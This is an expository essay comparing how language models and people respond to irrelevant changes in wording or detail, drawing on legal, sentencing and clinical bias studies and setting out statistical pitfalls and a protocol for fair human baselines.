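Klerman and Spamann (2024) gave 61 US federal judges a more ordinary case, since these judges don't normally hear war-crimes appeals. A woman had been badly injured while her friend was driving, and a court had valued her pain and similar losses at $750,000. Kansas law capped such compensation at $250,000, while Nebraska law had no cap. The judges had 50 minutes to decide which state's law applied.

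In some versions the court was in Wyoming, which applies the law of the state where the accident happened. In the others it was in South Dakota, which applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann took this to mean the state where the driver and passenger both lived at the time. The accident happened in either Kansas or Nebraska, and both people lived in the other state. The researchers also made one of them more sympathetic than the other, using details such as a job as a paramedic or a record of drug dealing.

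In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 the same materials word for word, running each of the eight versions 25 times. GPT-5 chose the legally correct answer, as Klerman and Spamann had defined it, in all 200 runs, while the judges chose it 52% of the time.

| Court | Accident | Correct answer by design | Judges who chose it | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | Kansas | Kansas (cap) | 3 of 5 | 50 of 50 |
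| Wyoming | Nebraska | Nebraska (no cap) | 7 of 8 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota | Kansas | Nebraska (no cap) | 16 of 25 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota | Nebraska | Kansas (cap) | 6 of 23 | 50 of 50 |

The judges' 52% depends heavily on South Dakota, which accounts for 48 of the 61 cases. Under Wyoming's clear rule, 10 of 13 judges (77%) chose the correct answer, compared with 22 of 48 (46%) under South Dakota's vaguer standard. The Wyoming figure is imprecise, with a 95% interval of roughly 50% to 92%, but it suggests a much smaller gap between judges and GPT-5 where the law is clear.

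### Mistakes or permitted discretion

Many of the judges' departures from the intended answer were plainly mistakes. In South Dakota, 14 of the 26 judges who departed from it argued that the driver and passenger lived in different states. That was true by the time of the trial, because the driver had moved, but the legal test depends on where they lived at the time of the accident. GPT-4o, which Posner and Saran had tested earlier, made the same mistake in 12 of the 21 departures they examined.

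Other departures may have been legitimate uses of discretion. The South Dakota standard lists the place of injury as a relevant factor, and the official commentary describes the shared home state only as "likely" to have the most significant relationship. Posner and Saran therefore doubt that a judge who applied the law of the accident state was necessarily wrong. The opinion they quote to illustrate this is a poor example, because the judge relied partly on the claim that the driver's residence in Nebraska may have been accidental, which their own appendix lists as a factual error.

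Some judges may have wanted to avoid an unjust result. Only 19 of the 61 judges applied the cap, although it was the intended answer for 28 of them. Two of the three Wyoming judges who departed from the rule openly cited a public policy exception. Posner and Saran caution that the sample is too small to show that judges were biased against the cap.

Sympathy had no clear effect on the judges in this experiment. They applied the cap, which benefits the driver, 33% of the time when the driver was more sympathetic and 29% of the time when the passenger was. The 95% interval for that 4-point difference is about ±23 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a substantial effect.

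Gemini 3 Pro matched GPT-5's 100%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 92%, GPT-4o 90%, and GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout 50% each. GPT-4.1's score is close to the judges' 52%, but its errors followed a different pattern. It always applied the law of the shared home state, so it was right every time in South Dakota and wrong every time in Wyoming, where the judges did best.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran treat GPT-4o's resemblance to students as evidence that it is a worse judge than the professionals. They reason that if it were better, students would have to be better judges too. This evidence is weak because it comes from one unusual appeal. Students could be worse judges overall and still handle the precedent in that appeal better.

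### A dice total before a shoplifting case

Researchers have also tested models on legal cases using published baselines. Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, adapted the German dice experiment for Jev, a model that returns choices and probabilities, rather than text, for other software to use. The prompt gave the total of two dice and then described a shoplifting case. Jev assigned probabilities to sentences from 3 to 9 months, from which the researchers calculated an average sentence. They collected 500 responses for each total from 2 to 12.

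The average was 6.25 months after a total of 3 and 6.55 months after a total of 9. That is a difference of 0.30 months, compared with 2.53 months for the junior lawyers in the original experiment. Jev's average would shift by 0.30 months if only 5 percentage points of probability moved from 3 months to 9 months, since 0.05 × 6 = 0.30.

The lawyers' shift in months was about eight times as large as Jev's, but the tasks were quite different. The lawyers had to judge the dice total as a prosecutor's demand, while Jev's prompt only mentioned the dice. A mere mention would probably have influenced lawyers less too. Jev's scale also ruled out the shortest and longest sentences the lawyers gave.

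Measuring the effects in standard deviations reverses the comparison. The published interval implies that Jev's repeated answers had a standard deviation of only about 0.07 months, which would make *d* roughly 4, compared with 0.80 for the lawyers. But the lawyers' standard deviation measures disagreement between people, while Jev's measures slight variation between runs of one model. Neither comparison shows whether Jev is more susceptible than a lawyer.

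Jev's probabilities could also be much more sensitive than its choices. On the disease problem, Jev chose the certain option 100% of the time under gain wording and 97% under loss wording, but the loss wording raised the probability it assigned to the gamble by 34 percentage points. In an edited version of the problem, Jev always chose the certain option, and loss wording lowered the gamble's probability by 11 points. An evaluator who looked only at the choices would conclude that the wording barely affected Jev, but software that used its probabilities could behave differently under the two wordings.

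### Victims, companies and expert witnesses

In *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, Liu (2026) tested five models from 2025, including ChatGPT 5 Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Flash, for two biases that could affect a court. In the virtuous victim effect, people rate someone as more moral because that person has been harmed. In the halo effect, a favourable trait such as prestige influences an unrelated judgment. Liu aimed for ten valid answers from each model to each version of a case, and took the human figures from earlier studies.

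| Change to the case | Effect on people | Effect on the models |
|---|---|---|
| A classmate breaks a student's iPad instead of returning it intact | Student's moral rating rises by 0.5 points out of 9 | Rises by 0.5 to 1.9 points |
| The company accused of discrimination is prestigious | Compensation is 3 times as high | 1.6 to 3.1 times as high |
| The embezzler is a doctor instead of a receptionist | Sentence is 8 months longer | Between 3 months shorter and 13 months longer |
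| The expert witness comes from a less prestigious university | Death sentence is 1.5 points likelier on a 10-point scale | 0.1 to 0.6 points likelier |

The models were generally at least as sensitive as people to whether someone was a victim, and less sensitive to prestige. However, a single large award can change the averages substantially. Gemini 2.5 Flash awarded an average of $74.5 million against the prestigious company and $24.3 million against the ordinary one, a ratio of 3.1, close to the human ratio of 3. One of its awards against the prestigious company was $325 million. If the average covers ten answers, removing that award lowers the ratio to 1.9.

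Liu also reports that the models did not share people's bias against some victims of sexual assault. In earlier research, people gave less moral credit to victims who had initially consented to intimacy. But only two models rated both victims who had initially consented and victims who had not, and each gave every victim an average of 9 out of 9. One also gave a 9 to the same woman when no assault took place. With ratings at the top of the scale, the test had little chance of detecting the bias.

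Some of these sensitivities may not be defects. A doctor who steals from patients arguably abuses more trust than a receptionist who does the same, and a court may want to impose a larger penalty on a richer company to deter it. The broken iPad is a clearer test, because being the victim of an accident is not evidence of the student's character.

### Ten biases in clinical cases

In *Cognitive biases and artificial intelligence*, Wang and Redelmeier (2024) tested GPT-4 and Gemini-1.0-Pro for ten biases, using two versions of a short clinical case for each bias. They prompted the models to answer as 500 invented clinicians who differed in specialty, experience, gender and location. Petrova (2025) reports in *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning* that GPT-4 showed a strong bias in nine of the ten tests.

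Among direct comparisons with doctors, the largest difference came from a lung cancer case. GPT-4 recommended surgery in 75% of answers when the case gave survival figures and in 12% when it gave mortality figures. That 63-point gap is nearly twice the 34 points reported for physicians in earlier research. Using the same odds formula as for the framing experiments, *d* is about 1.7 for GPT-4 and 0.9 for the physicians.

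The comparison is only approximate, because the physicians chose as if they were the patients, whereas GPT-4 recommended a treatment to somebody else. The 500 invented clinicians were also not independent people, and their characteristics made no significant difference to GPT-4's biases. GPT-4 may have seen the human results in training, but copying them would have produced a gap of about 34 points rather than the 63 observed. Gemini-1.0-Pro showed no framing effect on the same case.

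Some of GPT-4's other sensitivities were even larger. It listed a lung clot as a possible diagnosis in every answer when a case began with the patient coughing up blood, but in only 26% of answers when the same case began with the patient's history of chronic lung disease. The order could be informative, since doctors often put the main complaint first, but that hardly justifies leaving out a dangerous condition. GPT-4 also judged a treatment inappropriate in 85% of answers when the patient did badly and in none when the patient did well.

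GPT-4 did better on a problem that clinicians often get wrong. A doctor needs to consider how common a disease is to work out the probability that a patient has it after a positive test. GPT-4 calculated this probability correctly in 94% of answers for a common disease and 93% for a rare one.

Both models are now several generations old. *Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes* examines a newer one by sorting its mistakes on medical exam questions into types of bias. In one example of anchoring, a model diagnoses a seizure because the patient has epilepsy, even though a heart trace points to a different cause of the collapse. The label "anchoring" describes the mistake but doesn't establish that the model is sensitive to the mention of epilepsy. To test that, an evaluator would have to remove the epilepsy from the question and see whether the answer changed.

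*Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* tests whether a patient's mistaken self-diagnosis can mislead widely used commercial models. The simulated patient sticks to the wrong explanation throughout the consultation, often using precise medical terms. The researchers warn that this setup may overstate the problem because real patients are usually less insistent. A self-diagnosis is some evidence about the illness, so a good doctor would consider it without automatically accepting it.

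*Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency in Neurodevelopmental Disorders* (2026) compares models directly with psychologists and psychiatrists. The task is to assess disability by using medical and psychological evidence to decide what support a person needs. As the title indicates, the models shared the experts' reductionist bias and inconsistent decisions, but a shared bias is still a defect if it leads to the wrong support.

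Warning a model about bias seems to help very little. In *Forewarning Artificial Intelligence about Cognitive Biases*, Wang and Redelmeier (2025) gave an OpenAI model ten clinical cases with and without the instruction "Please keep in mind cognitive biases and other pitfalls of reasoning". With the warning, the answers were 50% longer and discussed cognitive biases more than 100 times as often, but overall bias fell by only 6.9% and none of the biases disappeared. That reduction would shrink a 63-point gap to about 59 points. A similar instruction had not reduced philosophers' framing effects.

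## Design and statistical errors in the comparisons

Many of these comparisons can't show whether people or models are steadier, because the two sides also differed in sample size, instructions or test conditions. Some of these errors make people look more sensitive than they are, and others make them look steadier.

### Small samples look unstable

If two groups of ten people label the same text under the same prompt, their answers will rarely split in exactly the same way. Any measure of the difference between the groups will therefore usually be above zero, even though the text and prompt are identical.

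Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*, worked out how large this chance difference is for the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which banks can use to detect changes in credit risk. If each sample has *n* answers spread over *k* labels, chance alone produces an average divergence of about

(*k* − 1)/(4*n*).

The result is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Dividing by 0.69 converts it to bits, the unit of the formula given earlier. With four labels, the figures are:

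| Answers in each sample | Divergence from chance alone (nats) | Square root |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.075 | 0.27 |
| 30 | 0.025 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.0075 | 0.09 |

A study with ten human answers and 100 model answers per prompt would find about ten times as much divergence in the human answers as in the model answers, even if the prompt affected neither.

Li and colleagues collected exactly these numbers of answers. To estimate how much this raised people's scores, we need to know whether the scores are divergences or their square roots, which we can check using the paper's chi-square results. With ten answers per prompt, the chi-square for one text is roughly 40 times the divergence in nats. Reversing the offensiveness labels gave a total chi-square of 607.2 over about 150 texts (we estimate this number because the human study used roughly a tenth of the original collection). The average divergence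 is then 607.2/(40 × 150) ≈ 0.10, and its square root is 0.32, matching the published score. The same calculation matches the scores for the other eight edits to the offensiveness prompt to within about 0.01, so the published scores are almost certainly square roots.

With five labels and ten answers, the formula predicts that the square root would be 0.32 from chance alone, the same as the average human score. The formula is only approximate here because it needs at least five expected answers per label. Even so, most of the apparent instability in people's answers was probably noise.

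With the noise subtracted, reversing the labels shifted the models' answers much more than people's. It produced a divergence about 0.007 nats higher than replacing "or" with "and" did for people, and about 0.07 nats higher for models. Divergence grows with the square of a small shift, so this tenfold difference means that the models' answers moved roughly three times as far in percentage points. The human figure is rough and could be close to zero.

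A permutation test measures the noise directly and also works for small samples. Suppose seven of ten people call a text offensive under one prompt and four of ten do so under another, which gives a divergence of 0.046 nats. The evaluator pools the 20 answers, shuffles them into two new groups of ten, recalculates the divergence, and repeats this thousands of times. Shuffling breaks any link between the answers and the prompts, so the shuffled divergences show what chance alone would produce. They average 0.027, close to the formula's 0.025, and 37% of them are at least 0.046, so the difference between seven and four is very weak evidence of sensitivity.

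In a permutation test, the evaluator should keep each person's answers together when shuffling. Li and colleagues' chi-square tests assumed that answers to different texts were independent, but each annotator rated about 20 texts, and an easily offended annotator can give all 20 higher ratings. The evaluator should also compare samples of equal size, for example by repeatedly drawing ten of the model's 100 answers to compare with ten human answers.

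Even a divergence measured without noise is hard to picture. Richter, Ben-Ari and colleagues (2026), in *Sample complexity bounds for the Jensen-Shannon divergence*, convert it into a number of answers that is enough to tell two known distributions apart. In the earlier example, where the share of "offensive" answers rose from 20% to 60%, the divergence was 0.12 bits, so about 35 answers would be enough to identify which prompt produced them with at most a 5% chance of error. At 0.01 bits, the formula gives about 430 answers.

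### When a missing effect supports invariance

A study that finds no significant effect of a perturbation on people may simply have tested too few of them. Suppose 20 people read each wording and half of each group choose the safe option. The observed gap is zero, but its 95% interval is

0 ± 1.96 × 100 × √(0.5 × 0.5/20 + 0.5 × 0.5/20) ≈ 0 ± 31 points.

These data can't rule out a gap nearly as large as the one for accountants. If a model shows a significant 10-point gap over thousands of runs, the fact that only the model's gap is significant isn't evidence that the model is more sensitive. Narrowing the interval to ±10 points takes about 192 people per group.

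An equivalence test provides the missing evidence. An ordinary test assumes that there is no effect and looks for evidence against that assumption. An equivalence test assumes that the effect is at least as large as a threshold, say 10 points in either direction, and the evaluator may claim invariance only if the data contradict this. In practice, the evaluator checks whether the whole interval lies inside the threshold. A 90% interval is enough for a test at the usual 5% level, and a 95% interval is stricter. These invented results use a threshold of ±10 points:

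| 95% interval for the gap | Evidence of an effect? | Evidence that the gap is under 10 points? |
|---|---|---|
| 14 to 30 | Yes | No, the gap is larger |
| 2 to 8 | Yes | Yes |
| −4 to 5 | No | Yes |
| −9 to 21 | No | No, the result is inconclusive |

An effect can be both real and small enough to ignore. In Chandramouli and Gernand's experiment, GPT-4.1's gap after four cards was within the threshold, yet wording still had a significant effect in a regression. For students who had opened all four cards, the interval ran from −6 to 17 points. Chandramouli and Gernand correctly called this inconclusive rather than concluding that informed students were robust.

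Reliably showing equivalence also takes more than 192 people per group. With 192, the interval fits inside ±10 points only if the observed gap is almost exactly zero. To have an 80% chance of showing equivalence when the true gap is zero, an evaluator who uses a 95% interval needs about 525 people per group, and few human baselines are that large.

The evaluator has to set the threshold before seeing the results, because almost any system counts as robust if the threshold is generous enough. Chandramouli and Gernand tested 24 combinations of model and card limit, of which none was within ±5 points, two were within ±10, and six were within ±15. They set their threshold in a written plan after the first 360 runs and before the other 11,160.

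The right threshold depends on the consequences of a shift. If a model marks 200 essays, a 10-point change in the pass rate alters the results of at least 20 students. A school that would accept at most four changed results needs a threshold no wider than 2 points. Even then, more than four results could change, because changes from pass to fail and from fail to pass cancel out in the pass rate.

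### Repeated runs are not separate people

An evaluator who runs a model 30 times on each of four scenarios gets 120 answers, but they contain much less information than one answer to each of 120 scenarios. If one scenario is easy for the model, all 30 runs will tend to give the same answer.

The within-scenario correlation measures this similarity. It is 0 if two runs on one scenario are no more alike than runs on different scenarios, and 1 if they are always identical. For *m* runs on each scenario and a correlation of *r*, the equivalent number of independent answers is

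total runs / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*).

If answers to the same scenario have an assumed correlation of 0.5, then 120 answers from four scenarios run 30 times each are equivalent to 120/(1 + 29 × 0.5) = 120/15.5, or about eight, independent answers. For a share near 50%, the margin of error is about ±35 percentage points, instead of the ±9 that an evaluator would calculate by treating all 120 answers as independent. More runs barely help, because ten runs per scenario are already equivalent to about seven independent answers, and even a million would be equivalent to no more than eight. To learn much more, the evaluator has to add scenarios.

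Chandramouli and Gernand had 120 runs per wording on four topics, and they note that their intervals mainly cover variation between runs, not uncertainty about new scenarios. Each topic appeared in both wordings, which avoids part of the problem because a topic that encourages safe choices does so in both. But the framing gap can still vary by topic. After two cards, GPT-4.1's gap was 11 points overall and at most 1 point without the outbreak topic.

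To generalise beyond the scenarios tested, an evaluator has to treat the scenarios as a sample, as well as the people. Suppose the gaps on four scenarios are 0, 0, 2 and 42 points. The average is 11, but a 95% confidence interval based on the variation between scenarios runs from about −22 to 44. With so few scenarios, the evaluator can reasonably conclude only that one produced a large gap and the others didn't. With more scenarios, an evaluator can use a bootstrap or a statistical model that treats both scenarios and people as random samples. A bootstrap repeatedly draws a new set of scenarios from the original set and recalculates the gap.

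Human studies have the same weakness. If a thousand people all answer the disease problem, their answers give a precise estimate of its framing effect but almost no information about how framing effects vary between problems. People and models should therefore answer the same set of items, so that the evaluator can compare their shifts item by item.

### Dividing by a very small spread

The standardised effect size *d* can mislead when one side of the comparison hardly varies.

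Suppose an irrelevant number raises both the judges' average sentence and a model's average sentence by two months. If the judges' sentences have a standard deviation of six months, *d* is 2/6 = 0.33. If the model's repeated answers have a standard deviation of half a month, *d* is 2/0.5 = 4. The model looks twelve times as sensitive, even though both averages rose by the same amount.

As in the dice test of Jev, the two spreads measure different things. A model's spread depends partly on temperature, a setting that controls how random its word choices are. Lowering the temperature can make *d* grow without limit even if the average shift stays the same.

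The simplest remedy is to report the shift in its original units. An evaluator who needs a common scale can divide each shift by the human standard deviation, which gives 0.33 for both the judges and the model in this example.

### Unequal instructions, practice and time

When one clause sits inside another, readers have to connect words that are far apart. In "The keys that the guard near the doors holds are rusty", they must match "are" with "keys" and ignore "guard" and "doors". In 2022, Lakretz and colleagues found that people handled difficult sentences of this kind better than language models did.

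Lampinen pointed out in 2023 that, in a comparison on nested sentences, the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When Lampinen added a few examples to the prompt, models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than people had faced (described in Millière and Rathkopf, 2024, *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*).

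The same mismatch can distort a test of sensitivity. In this invented example, each figure is the gap, in percentage points, between answers to two equivalent wordings.

| | No practice | Ten practice items with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| People | 18 | 5 |
| Model | 20 | 6 |

People and the model have almost the same gap when both are trained or both are untrained. But an evaluator who compares trained people with an untrained model will find a gap of 5 points for the people and 20 for the model, and conclude that the model is four times as sensitive.

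Firestone, in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, explains such mistakes with a distinction from linguistics between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does in a particular test. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that objects fall, but they stare longer at an object that seems to float than at one that rests on a surface. They may drop toys because they can't control their hands well rather than because they don't understand gravity.

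Firestone recommends giving machines human limitations, giving people the limitations of machines, or adapting the task to each. Elsayed and colleagues took the first approach when they designed image alterations to work through a simulated eye. To illustrate the third, Firestone describes research on how well people and vision models recognise small pieces of a photograph. People's accuracy fell sharply below a certain size, while the models' accuracy declined gradually. But the researchers had chosen the pieces by testing people. When another team chose pieces by testing a model, the model's accuracy also fell sharply.

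Choosing perturbations by their effect on only the model or only people can create an apparent difference in robustness between the two. An evaluator who tries 100 perturbations on a model, keeps the ten with the largest effects and then tests people on those ten will probably find that people are steadier. Evaluators can avoid this by choosing the perturbations before testing the model or people. Alternatively, they can choose half by their effect on people and half by their effect on the model, then measure all the effects again with new answers.

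Testing people and models under equal conditions doesn't remove every difference between them. Firestone cites an experiment in which nine vision models performed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same, a task that people find trivial. He concludes that the test conditions alone don't explain this difference.

It can also be unclear which conditions are equal for people and models. Lewis and Mitchell gave both groups letter puzzles such as "if ABC changes to ABD, what does MNO change to?", and then rearranged the alphabet. The models did worse, and Lewis and Mitchell took this as evidence that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the rearranged puzzles required counting positions in the alphabet, which the models did unreliably without a programming tool. Millière and Rathkopf add that people may find the counting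 easier because they can look back at the rearranged alphabet.

Unequal thinking time causes similar problems. A person may take a minute over a question that a model has to answer with a single letter, or a model may write pages of reasoning before answering a question that people had to rush. Published baselines seldom include enough detail to check for this. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined 101 reports on benchmarks for models that process images and text. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit for the people.

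Whether an evaluator should remove such differences depends on what the evaluation is meant to establish. To find out what a model can do, the evaluator should give it instructions, examples and time to reason. To decide whether a hospital's software is safe, the evaluator should test the model the way the software uses it. If the software allows only a one-word answer, a sensitivity that disappears when the model reasons first is still a defect in that software.

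### Perturbations that people miss or see twice

People can't respond to a change they can't see. Firestone notes that some alterations to images are too small to change what an ordinary computer display shows, so people see the original picture. Similarly, web pages usually show two consecutive spaces as one, so an evaluator who tests extra spaces in an online survey may be showing participants the original text.

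People may also skip the sentence that changed. Suppose an edit to the instructions shifts attentive readers' responses by 20 points, but 60% of participants have stopped reading the instructions. The average shift is 0.4 × 20 = 8 points, and the evaluator may conclude that people are robust. Asking participants at the end what the instructions said would reveal the problem.

Showing people both versions of a question can make them look less sensitive to wording than they are, because some notice the change and repeat their first answer to be consistent. Suppose 70% of people choose the safe option under gain wording and 30% under loss wording when each person sees only one version. Then suppose each person answers both versions, with half starting on each, and half of the participants copy their first answer. If the rest answer as they would have with only one version, the measured gap between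 the wordings falls from 40 percentage points to 20.

| Answers included | Gain wording | Loss wording | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 70% | 30% | 40 points |
| Second answers | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| All answers | 60% | 40% | 20 points |

A model that reads each version of a question in a new conversation has no earlier answer to copy, so the fair comparison is with people's first answers. An evaluator who wants to know whether people and models correct themselves needs to show the model both versions in one conversation. In either case, randomising the order in which people see the versions lets the evaluator separate the effect of wording from the effect of coming second. Placing unrelated questions between the two versions can make the change less noticeable.

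### Ceilings and floors

A group that nearly always gives the same answer has little room to shift. Suppose a typo halves the odds of a correct answer for both people and a model. People who were right 98% of the time have odds of 49 to 1, which fall to 24.5 to 1, or 96%. A model that was right 60% of the time has odds of 1.5 to 1, which fall to 0.75 to 1, or 43%. People lose 2 percentage points and the model loses 17, although the typo had the same effect on the odds.

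The choice of scale can also hide a practical improvement. When Chandramouli and Gernand pooled all versions of the scenarios, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a gap of 30 percentage points with no cards and 8 with four cards. The effect of wording on the odds was the same in both conditions, but the gap in points was smaller with cards because most of the model's choices were already safe. Percentage points are enough for a user who cares how many decisions change, but a researcher who wants to know whether the model has become less responsive to wording also needs the odds.

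A model that doesn't understand a task may guess at random, and it can then look perfectly robust because a perturbation can't make random guesses any worse. *CogBattery* (2026) compares 54 openly available models with people on text versions of 13 psychological tasks. To address this problem, it includes a check limited to models that reach a minimum level of performance. Several differences from people remained among those models, so failure to do the task can't explain all the differences.

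The best items for testing sensitivity are ones that neither people nor the model answer almost unanimously. A short pilot can identify these items, as long as the evaluator excludes the pilot answers from the final results. Reporting the share of each answer before the perturbation lets readers judge how far the answers could have shifted.

### Choosing the people

"Human" performance sometimes means the performance of one person. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, mention a claim, based on a study with a single human annotator, that a program had surpassed people at classifying images. They also warn against using members of the research team as participants, who know too much about the test.

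Online annotators are cheaper than professionals, but they are a valid baseline for a doctor's or judge's work only if they respond to the perturbation as doctors or judges do. Suppose a model's risk estimates shift by 15 points when a case is reworded. If annotators shift by 20 points and doctors by 5, the model looks robust compared with the annotators but defective compared with the doctors. The earlier experiments suggest that researchers can't assume in advance whether laypeople and professionals will perform alike. Accountants responded to framing about as much as students did, but senior doctors predicted deaths much better than patients' representatives did.

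Annotators are also a selected group. Li and colleagues accepted only people with an approval rating above 99% on the recruitment platform and excluded anyone who failed an attention check. Careful workers may be less affected by typos but more likely to notice and follow a changed instruction. The selection could therefore bias the human baseline in either direction.

When experts are scarce, each one can answer many items. If 30 doctors answer 20 cases each, and two answers from the same doctor have a correlation of 0.1, the formula for repeated runs gives 600/(1 + 19 × 0.1), or about 207 independent answers. That is far more than the 30 they would give by answering one case each, provided each doctor sees only one version of each case. The evaluator can also give the same cases to a larger group of annotators. If the two groups' answers shift by similar amounts, the evaluator has some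 justification for using annotators on other cases of the same kind.

### A short protocol

These steps combine the remedies above with published advice on human baselines.

1. **Define the claim.** Name the task, the perturbation and the people whose work the model would do. State whether the test concerns what the model can do at its best or how it behaves in a particular product.

2. **Check that the perturbation leaves the right answer unchanged.** For *Brittlebench* (2026), three experts compared original and altered versions of 35 items for each benchmark and type of change, looking for problems such as a broken logical relation or a corrupted technical term. A sample of 35 has limits. If the experts find no problems, up to about 8% of all the altered items could still be faulty.

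3. **Write the analysis plan before collecting the main data.** Include the threshold for invariance, the unit of measurement and the rules for excluding answers. Calculate how many people and items the test needs for a good chance of detecting a shift or showing that it is below the threshold.

4. **Use many items, including new ones.** New items reduce the chance that the model remembers the human result. Choose them without looking at which side they make look worse.

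5. **Give people and the model the same material.** Match the instructions, examples, answer options and opportunity to reason. *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (2025) also advises using similar tasks and instructions for both. Where an exact match is impossible, record the difference.

6. **Run a pilot with people.** Cowley and colleagues recommend checking that participants understand the task and that it is not unexpectedly tiring. The pilot can also reveal whether participants notice the perturbation and whether their answers are close to a ceiling.

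7. **Randomise.** Assign people to versions at random, vary the order of items, and start a new conversation for each model run unless the test concerns memory.

8. **Repeat the unchanged prompt.** Give it to a second group of people and run it again on the model. The differences between these repeats show how much variation would occur without any perturbation.

9. **Compare the shifts directly.** Calculate an interval for the human shift, another for the model's shift and a third for the difference between them, allowing for variation between people and between items.

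10. **Report enough for someone else to judge the baseline.** *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, asks for the number of participants, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them, the conditions of the test and any differences from the model's test. If there is no human baseline, the standard asks for an explanation of why one would be inappropriate or infeasible.

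## Whether human robustness is a sound standard for AI

Suppose an evaluator follows this protocol and finds that a rewording shifts a model's answers by 15 percentage points and people's by 2. Even if both figures are accurate, the evaluator needs a reason to treat the human result as the standard for the model.

### Reasons to use the human standard

One reason to judge AI against human robustness is that it shows invariance is achievable. If teachers give an essay the same mark when two of its words are misspelt, the essay evidently contains enough information for consistent marking, so a developer can't blame changes in a model's marks on an ambiguous task. A steadier model would be even better evidence, because it would show that software can mark consistently too.

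Another reason to use human robustness as a standard is that users expect it. People often judge what a model can do by generalising from a few answers. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of such judgments. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw its answer to a different question, and then revised their estimate.

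The paper illustrates the danger with two imaginary models. One can do only arithmetic, and the other can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at the simpler single-variable calculus. Users who see the second model solve advanced problems may trust it with all three subjects. If they ask it equal numbers of questions on each, it will be right 67% of the time, while the first model, used only for arithmetic, will always be right. In the real data, when the stakes were high, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than less capable ones on the questions people chose to give them.

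Vafa and colleagues did not test perturbations, but the same problem could arise with them. A nurse who sees a model assess a case sensibly will probably expect the same assessment when a colleague describes the case in other words. But people can have mistaken expectations about other people too. Few patients would guess that a doctor's choice can depend on whether outcomes are described in terms of survival or mortality. Surprising sensitivities are a good reason to warn users, but a sensitivity isn't a defect just because it is surprising.

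Fairness is another reason to expect at least human robustness from a model that takes over someone's work. A defendant shouldn't face a more erratic decision because a court has replaced a judge with software. Britain has adopted a similar principle for self-driving vehicles. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making these vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The government's consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026) explains that this is higher than the standard of the average driver, because the average includes distracted and drunk drivers. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence still thought it was too low. The principles must also aim to make the roads safer overall than they would be without the vehicles.

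### When people are steady for the wrong reason

People can be robust to a change because they have missed something relevant. Suppose an entry on a hospital form changes from "no known allergies" to "allergies not known". The first suggests that somebody checked, and the second that nobody did. A tired reader may treat them as the same, while a model may recommend asking about allergies only after the second. The model is right to respond differently, but the human standard would count this difference as a defect.

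An evaluator can reduce this risk by showing careful readers both versions side by side and asking whether the right answer should change. This works less well when a change matters for statistical reasons. For example, unusual misspellings in a patient's message might signal confusion after a stroke, and readers comparing two messages might not think of that. Records of what happened to patients, like the 30-day clot rates in the triage study, would be a better guide.

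### When people have the same fault

If people share a fault, a model can match them and still make bad decisions. Doctors are less likely to perform bypass surgery on patients who have just turned 80 than on patients about to turn 80. A model that copied this pattern would meet the human standard while treating nearly identical patients differently.

When a model shares a sensitivity with people, the resemblance isn't independent evidence that the sensitivity is harmless, because models learn from text that people wrote. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) suggests that models may copy a bias from text that explicitly describes it as a bias. If so, research papers that document human errors could help spread those errors to models.

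A defender of the human standard can reply that patients are no worse off with a model that performs at least as well as the doctors. That is a reasonable argument for allowing the model, but not for leaving the fault in place. A developer may also be able to correct a model with one update, whereas changing the habits of thousands of doctors could take years.

### One error repeated in every case

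Two doctors may make different mistakes, which is why patients seek second opinions. Suppose an irrelevant detail leads a doctor or a model to a wrong decision in 5% of cases. If two doctors err independently, both will be wrong in 0.25% of cases. If both opinions come from one model that answers consistently, both will be wrong in nearly 5% of cases.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports an average correlation of about 0.68 between the forecasting errors of copies of the same model. By the formula given earlier for repeated runs, ten copies are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters (10/(1 + 9 × 0.68)).

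Using models from different developers may not help much. On 568 forecasting questions, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined over 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors.

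Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers, each using a randomly chosen model to select the top quarter of applicants for interview. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% (0.75²⁰) if the employers had picked at random. But random selection is a poor comparison, because 20 perfect recruiters with the same vacancy would all reject the same 75% of applicants.

The evidence on shared errors is also disputed, since two models may fail on the same questions only because those questions are hard. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) adjusts for difficulty and finds that the excess agreement between models shrinks substantially and in some cases reverses. However, its method estimates difficulty from the models' own mistakes, so a question can look hard because all the models share a mistake. For one of its main datasets, the paper could not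 determine which explanation was correct. For a patient who wants a second opinion, the cause of a shared mistake matters less than whether a human doctor would also have made it.

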